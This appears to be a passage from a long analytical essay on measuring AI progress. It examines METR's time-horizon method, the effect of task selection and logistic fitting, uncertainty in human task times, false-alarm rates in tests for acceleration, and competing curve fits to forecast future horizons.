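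A small cluster of tasks can still distort the result for one model. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four. METR had only six tasks in the longer range at the time, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a weakness in cybersecurity could have looked like a limit on task length.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, on a cluster of four public machine-learning tasks. Success rose from 0% to 100% on one task, from 25% to 100% on another, from 25% to 86% on a third, and from 50% to 100% on the fourth. Together, these gains add only 1.3 percentage points to a plain average over 228 tasks, but they account for most of the 40% drop in Opus 4.6's time horizon when METR leaves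 out the public tasks.

### Which tasks go in

More tasks reduce the random error, but the curve's shape depends on which tasks the designers include. Suppose AI becomes able to do all easy tasks during 2023, all medium ones during 2024 and all hard ones during 2025. Three invented suites would record this history very differently:

| Share of easy, medium and hard tasks | Score at end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Apparent pace |
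|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | Slowing down |
| A third of each | 33% | 67% | 100% | Constant |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 20% | 50% | 100% | Speeding up |

Time horizons remove much of this problem. Suppose the easy tasks take people up to 10 minutes, the medium ones up to an hour and the hard ones up to six hours. Suppose also that at the end of 2024, AI can do every task that takes people up to an hour and none that takes longer. Its horizon is then about an hour on all three suites. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

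### How close single tasks come to all or nothing

Real tasks resemble the simulated switches fairly closely. METR makes about six attempts at each task, and it reports that GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt for about two-thirds of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, all six results would agree on only 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶).

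Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% we would expect if METR's curves were right and the attempts were independent.

Much of the difference probably arises because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A model that always solves five of ten two-hour tasks and never solves the other five has the same average as one with a 50% chance on each. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that ignoring this variation makes METR's 80% horizons too long by roughly a factor of ten. To succeed on 80% of tasks of a given length, a model must also solve most of the unusually hard ones. Moss thinks this error mainly affects the level of the trend and shifts forecast dates by no more than about a year.

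The share of tasks with mixed results gives a rough idea of how quickly a task goes from unsolvable to reliably solved as models improve, which unanimous results from one model don't show. METR's tasks cover about 15 doublings of length, from three seconds to 30 hours. If they were spread evenly over those doublings and 17% gave mixed results at any time, a typical task would stay mixed for about 2.6 doublings of the frontier horizon, or 11 months at METR's pace since 2023. The expected 40% would imply more than two years. Single tasks therefore seem to switch over months, which is gradual compared with the simulation but quick compared with the trend.

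### A comparison with electronic components

Concentrated gains also occur outside AI. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic parts. For each capability, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, they found the value that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the highest such value to date. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance.

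Across 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes of advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% when the researchers varied the minimum rise that counted as an advance from about 12% to a doubling. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

These percentages are weaker evidence of abruptness than they seem. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year, because advances would seldom occur in consecutive years. The 79% is also high partly because every window had to start with a large gain. The better evidence of abruptness is that most years brought no substantial advance.

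An index that averaged all 204 capabilities would still look fairly steady, because independent advances at that rate would total about 22 a year, give or take four or five. For a single capability, the typical wait for an advance would be about nine years, and the rate alone would not be enough to predict when it would come. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to improve forecasts based on a capability's own history by adding 20 indicators about the surrounding products and manufacturers, but the forecasts got worse.

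### Does the logistic curve make the exponential automatic?

*How to game the METR plot* raises the suspicion that METR's method nearly guarantees an exponential, a stronger criticism than that averaging smooths out the results. Its author argues that once you assume a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. To test this, the author used only each model's overall score and a fixed slope of 0.7, ignoring which tasks the model had solved, and recovered much the same exponential.

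That result follows from the mathematics. In METR's formula, logit p = a − b·log₂(t), suppose the slope b is the same for every model. The best-fitting a is then the one that satisfies

Σ w·(S − p) = 0

Here S is the model's observed success rate on a task, p is the rate the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight. The weighted sum of predicted successes must equal the weighted sum of actual ones. For a given suite and slope, the horizon therefore depends only on the weighted total score, not on which tasks the model solved.

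METR normally fits a separate slope for each model, so the lengths of the tasks a model solves do affect its time horizon. But when METR predicted results on task families left out of the fit, a single shared slope did better than separate ones. Nguyen and Fithian got the same result on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. So the post is right that a time horizon contains little information beyond the total score.

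METR fits a logistic curve to each model separately, without using release dates, so the fitting doesn't itself make horizons rise over time. If someone shuffled the dates among the models, every horizon would stay the same and the trend would disappear. For the seven models in the earlier table comparing METR's old and revised tasks, horizons on the revised tasks rise in order of release, with only o3 and Claude Opus 4 out of order. Only seven of the 5,040 possible orderings are at least that close to perfect order. METR's choice of models does favour a rising order, because it tends to choose models it expects to be near the frontier.

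A new model would also have had to solve several more tasks, not just one, to stay on trend. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that were between one and four hours long. That range covers two doublings, so each doubling within it took roughly seven more solved tasks. At the 165-day doubling time METR measured on that suite, a model released six months after the last record would have needed to solve about eight more.

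A similar trend appears without the logistic curve. In the discussion under the post, a METR employee replaced the curve with a straight line and still got exponential growth, though with enormous error bars. A reader estimated the success rate separately around each task length, assuming no overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. After seeing this, one of the critics leaned towards accepting that the logistic fit didn't matter, and guessed that it would have taken months without progress to break the trend.

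METR later tried eleven alternative methods on Opus 4.6, including curves with fatter tails and a rolling average over tasks of similar length. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 among the reasonable methods, and most other models' horizons varied less. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 35%, the largest reduction METR found for recent models, lengthens the doubling time to 5.0 months.

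The logistic curve causes some distortions. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that its two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore get a shorter 80% horizon. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, especially in the 80% horizon, but these distortions don't explain several years of growth.

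The post also questions whether task length predicts success outside the very short tasks. One reader repeated METR's analysis of average success rates without the tasks that take people seconds. Success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length, compared with 7.2 when those tasks were included. But length explained only 51% of the variation in success among the longer tasks, down from 83% across all tasks. Some drop was likely because removing the shortest tasks narrows the range of lengths, but length still leaves about half the variation among the longer tasks unexplained.

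### What the conversion to minutes decides

The criticism still holds in part for the size of each step. Suppose a suite's tasks are evenly spaced over 15 doublings of length, and each model solves every task up to a certain length, its horizon, and none longer. Each percentage point on the average score then adds 0.15 doublings to the horizon, anywhere on the scale. If scores rise by 18 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four and a half months. If scores stop rising, the horizon stops growing. The conversion turns steady score gains into exponential growth in minutes, but the steady gains themselves have to come from the models.

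On METR's original suite, GPT-5 scored about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%, according to a comment under the post. The same results give time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, so an improvement that may look modest as a score looks like a doubling as a horizon. The horizons differ so much because the suite had few long tasks. Its 14 tasks between one and four hours made up 8% of the total and covered two doublings in length, so each percentage point corresponded to about a quarter of a doubling.

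A doubling of the horizon in minutes has a clear meaning, but as Lewis's objection implies, ability needn't have doubled. The conversion to minutes also makes the agreement between suites less impressive, because steady gains in score will appear as exponential growth in the horizon on any suite whose tasks range from seconds to days and get harder with length.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the conversion by changing the formula to

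logit p = a − b·f(log₂ t)

The function f is a flexible curve that can flatten or steepen but never fall. All 26 models share it, so every model's results help determine its shape. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and these curves predicted no better than the straight line. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy for task families left out of the fit.

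This curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. The corrections are largest for six models whose horizons METR had estimated at between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

METR's straight line therefore makes growth in horizons, measured in minutes, look steadier than it was, but only in this region. With the flexible curve, a modest gain in ability should make horizons jump from a few minutes to about half an hour, whereas METR's method spreads the same gain evenly.

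The long rise in METR's chart doesn't come from the straight-line assumption. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, a, without converting it into minutes. After they chose the scale that matched best, these abilities agreed almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). This is less surprising than it seems, because both numbers depend mostly on total scores. The agreement suggests that METR's chart is a good record of which models do better on its suite, and by how much on the logit scale, even where its minutes are misleading.

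The conversion could go wrong again on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond that. The week-long tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November are longer than any in those data. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 100 hours, horizons will increase rapidly across that range without a matching gain in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons will seem to stall.

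### When the human times are uncertain

METR's usual fit also treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider and the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic timing error could shift them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at METR's pace since 2023. So a forecast of when AI will reach a given horizon could be several months off even if the doubling time is right.

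Random errors in task lengths don't affect all models equally. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, because an error in that direction makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. The strongest models' horizons depend most on these tasks.

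METR used a simulation to estimate how errors in the human task times affect models' horizons. It added extra random errors to the times and refitted the horizons, repeating this 200 times for each amount of extra error. It then extrapolated from how the horizons changed as the errors grew to estimate what they would be with no errors. At 50% success, the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This extrapolation is risky, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

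Over the period since GPT-4, the simulated correction lengthens the average doubling time only slightly, from 4.6 months to 5.0, in line with ErnestScribbler's result. Over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, it lengthens the doubling time by more than a fifth, from 3.2 months to 3.9. The recent acceleration is therefore less certain than the long rise, and extrapolations from the last few models should allow for that uncertainty.

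## How often the tests miss an artifact or raise a false alarm

A test of an AI trend can miss something that is there, such as a widening gap on fresh tasks, or raise a false alarm about something that isn't, such as a change of pace. Nobody knows the right answer for real data, so researchers can count these errors only in simulated data, where they decide what is true.

### Grading a test on data with a known answer

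1. Simulate many datasets that contain the effect, and many that lack it but are otherwise the same.
2. Run the whole analysis on each one, including any step that picks out frontier models or searches for a break in the trend.
3. Count how often the analysis overlooks the effect when it is there (the miss rate) and how often it finds the effect when it isn't (the false-alarm rate).
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise and data, because both rates depend on them.

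Leaving the search out of step 2 can make a test look much better than it is. Suppose a test for a change of pace has a 5% false-alarm rate at any one date. An analyst who tries ten dates and reports the best one would have a 40% false-alarm rate if the ten results were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The true rate is lower because neighbouring dates give similar results, and estimating it requires a simulation that includes the search.

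*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a paper from another field, presents a method for finding the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task goes wrong and tests it on simulated curves. The method falsely reported a drop in only a few percent of flat curves and reliably found sudden drops. It couldn't pick out one decisive step in a slow decline, because there wasn't one. A search for a single break in an AI trend could have the same trouble with progress that speeds up gradually.

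### Epoch's simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon Epoch's method would detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. In a typical simulation, 600 models come out at random dates between 2020 and 2030, and capability starts rising faster at the beginning of 2027. Each model's capability has a random error, typically 0.05 units. Thirty benchmarks get harder at the old rate throughout. Each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and only scores between 5% and 95% count.

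That gives each model at most seven or eight scores. The real data average 7.4 per model, so the simulation is realistic in this respect.

Ho and colleagues then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, as they would with real data. They fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimated capabilities, choosing the bend date that gave the best fit. They counted an acceleration if the line was more than twice as steep after the bend as before.

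When all the models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did.

The method also detected acceleration in simulations that had none. The false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

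Chance may have contributed to the quick detections, as it did to the false alarms. Soon after the trend bends, the new slope depends on very few frontier models, so one unusually good model can make it look twice as steep. Capability has historically risen by 0.55 units a year, so doubling that rate adds only 0.14 extra units in three months, less than three times the typical error in one model's capability estimate. An eightfold rate would add that much in under two weeks, yet the method detected large accelerations little sooner than small ones.

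Ho and colleagues report how long detection took, which isn't the same as a miss rate. A true doubling lies exactly on their threshold. If the estimated ratio is as likely to be too low as too high, a single check on a fixed date would miss about half of all true doublings. Checking repeatedly would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

### How much an alarm should change your mind

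An alarm changes the odds that an acceleration is real as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of an alarm if it is real / chance of an alarm if it isn't)

With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm would multiply the odds of an artifact by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the detector never missed one.

| False-alarm rate | Largest possible multiplier | Confidence after an alarm, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
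|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7.1 | 88% | 44% |
| 38% | 2.6 | 72% | 23% |
| 54% | 1.9 | 65% | 17% |

If the detector catches only 80% of real accelerations, the multiplier for an alarm at the average false-alarm rate falls to 2.1. The absence of an alarm is then slightly more informative than an alarm, because it multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.62, or 0.32. That lowers a 50% probability of a real acceleration to 24%.

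Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence. They call their detection rule ad hoc and suggest that established time-series methods might do better.

### The break of spring 2024

On real data, the method put the break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just below the method's threshold of 2, so it didn't detect an acceleration.

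The real data gave a ratio of 1.95, which is hardly different from the arbitrary threshold of 2. Simulated worlds with steady progress reached 2 in 38% of cases on average, so they must reach 1.95 at least that often. False alarms may be rarer when the data cover well over a year after the break, as the real data do, but this result alone is still weak evidence of a change.

The estimate also depends on how far back the data go. When Ho and colleagues included their sparse results from before 2023, the ratio fell to 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

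Later models provide better evidence, because a break caused by noise should fade as new results arrive. METR's horizons instead kept growing at the faster rate or above it through early 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. On three of the four metrics, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep.

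The fourth metric, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test may have missed one, because only about a year of data came from before reasoning models. Progress on WeirdML may also have really differed from progress on the other metrics, since WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't trained for much. Misses are a general problem with so few models, as they were in Costa's comparison of METR's two suites.

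### When a policy depends on the answer

Errors in these tests now have practical consequences. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when overall progress becomes twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment of the company that Anthropic has already crossed it.

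METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The benchmark data therefore make some acceleration likely but don't establish whether the rate has doubled. METR also had interviews and internal data.

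Choosing the break date after seeing the results can greatly change such estimates. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The highest estimate came from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before the jump, which makes the slope after the break depend almost entirely on one new model.

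### Four curves through the same data

Researchers who agree that progress has been fast may still be unable to tell what shape the trend has. Moss refitted METR's results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with a Bayesian model that estimated each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability together, and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss tried four shapes for how ability rises with time: a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially; a quadratic, which speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a saturating curve, which levels off.

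All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, and their Brier scores were nearly identical. But their forecasts for 50% time horizons were far apart:

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
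| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss considers these intervals too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend well. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points. But the older models added a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well.

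Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, fitted a line with a bend, which Moss hadn't tried. The best fit put the bend in early 2024, where the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. A procedure for combining forecasts gave the bent line 64% of the weight, but the bent line fitted only slightly better than the straight one, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

Moss's other main finding, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, is more doubtful. Moss assumed that METR's figures describe a task of average difficulty for its length, but withdrew the assumption after METR's staff pointed out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks, easy and hard. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspects that Moss's model treated errors in estimated human times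 as differences in difficulty.

### What would separate two of the curves

To tell two curves apart, researchers need an observation from a time when the gap between them is large compared with the noise. For example, on Moss's straight line, the horizon grows from one month to 125 years in 46 months, doubling every 4.4 months. On the quadratic, the same growth takes 25 months.

Suppose the two curves met in December 2025, at a horizon of five hours. That is close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A quadratic through that point with Moss's two crossing dates stays within half a doubling of the straight line all the way back to early 2023, so it is no surprise that past data can't separate them. After 2025, they diverge:

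| Date | Straight line | Quadratic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 34 hours | 65 hours | 0.9 doublings |
| June 2027 | 87 hours | 270 hours | 1.6 doublings |
| December 2027 | 230 hours | 1,200 hours | 2.4 doublings |

Suppose models typically fall half a doubling above or below the trend, and METR's measurements add an error of the same size. The combined error is about 0.7 doublings (√(0.5² + 0.5²)). If an analyst picks whichever curve is closer to a new result, the chance of choosing wrongly falls to 5% when the curves' forecasts are 2.3 doublings apart, or 3.3 times the combined error. The curves reach that gap in about November 2027. A frontier model from that month would favour the quadratic if its horizon were well above 450 hours (11 working weeks), and the straight line if it were well below.

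The newest models have a reported horizon of about a work week (40 hours), which lies between this month's two predictions. This result favours the straight line by odds of only about 1.5 to 1.

Measuring an 11-week horizon would be very hard, because METR would need tasks that take people months. The error may also be larger than assumed here. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an error of about 0.9 doublings, which would delay a clear answer until mid-2028. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs.

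Comparing growth rates would be more practical than waiting for one very long horizon. During 2027, the horizon should double every 4.4 months if the straight line is right and every 2.8 months if the quadratic is right. If METR tested four frontier models at the start of the year and four at the end, all on the same tasks, the chance of picking the wrong curve would be about 7%, assuming independent errors. But steady gains in ability could still look like the quadratic if very long tasks are barely harder for AI than moderately long ones, which Nguyen and Fithian warn is possible.

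### When a simulation reproduces the line

A simulation can have low error rates and still leave the cause of a trend open. If a null simulation, in which models never improve, produces a line just like METR's, it shows that selection alone can produce such a line, but not that selection produced the real one.

Rain and a burst pipe can both make a street wet. Showing that a burst pipe would wet the street doesn't establish whether a pipe burst. Checking the roofs would help, because only rain would wet them.

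Likewise, a straight line isn't evidence for selection over steady progress if both would usually produce one. A match is even weaker evidence if researchers adjusted the simulation until it fitted. A failure to match counts only against the version of selection they simulated.

Researchers can remedy this by comparing several features at once, after fixing the simulation's settings from other data. Those settings include measurement error, the spread in ability and the number of attempts. Researchers can take the number of attempts from release lists and developers' records.

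| Feature | Steady progress with measurement error | No progress, but ever more models |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the record | Can match the real line | Can match the real line |
| Scatter around the line | About the size expected from measurement error and differences between models | Long flat stretches and large jumps |
| Median model | Rises with the record | Stays flat |
| New records | Frequent and mostly small | Rare unless the number of models grows very fast |

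If the models on METR's chart never improved and their number doubled every year, they would set only about 0.7 new records a year, and each record would have to double the time horizon about four times to match the real slope.

The real records look very different from the simulated ones. In the 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at least five models set new records on METR's revised tasks: o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Together they doubled the horizon about four times, an average of 0.8 doublings each. Only about one in a thousand runs of the simulation would produce five or more records in that time. If the number of models grew tenfold each year instead, about one run in nine would, so it matters that researchers take this growth rate from actual counts.

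There is less evidence about ordinary models, but it supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, scores 1.66 on Epoch's scale, slightly higher than the original GPT-4's 1.60.

Researchers should count how often a single simulated world matches all four features. If each feature matched in 30% of runs and the matches were independent, all four would match in fewer than 1% of runs. But the features are related, because a world with large jumps will usually also have few records, so multiplying the separate rates could make selection look less plausible than it is.

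Researchers should also test the combined comparison on simulated worlds with steady progress, selection alone or a mixture of both, and count how often it picks the wrong one. They should include a world in which companies train steadily towards the test. That world could match steady progress on all four features, with a rising median and frequent small records, so the comparison would miss the artifact nearly every time unless it also included results on fresh tasks.
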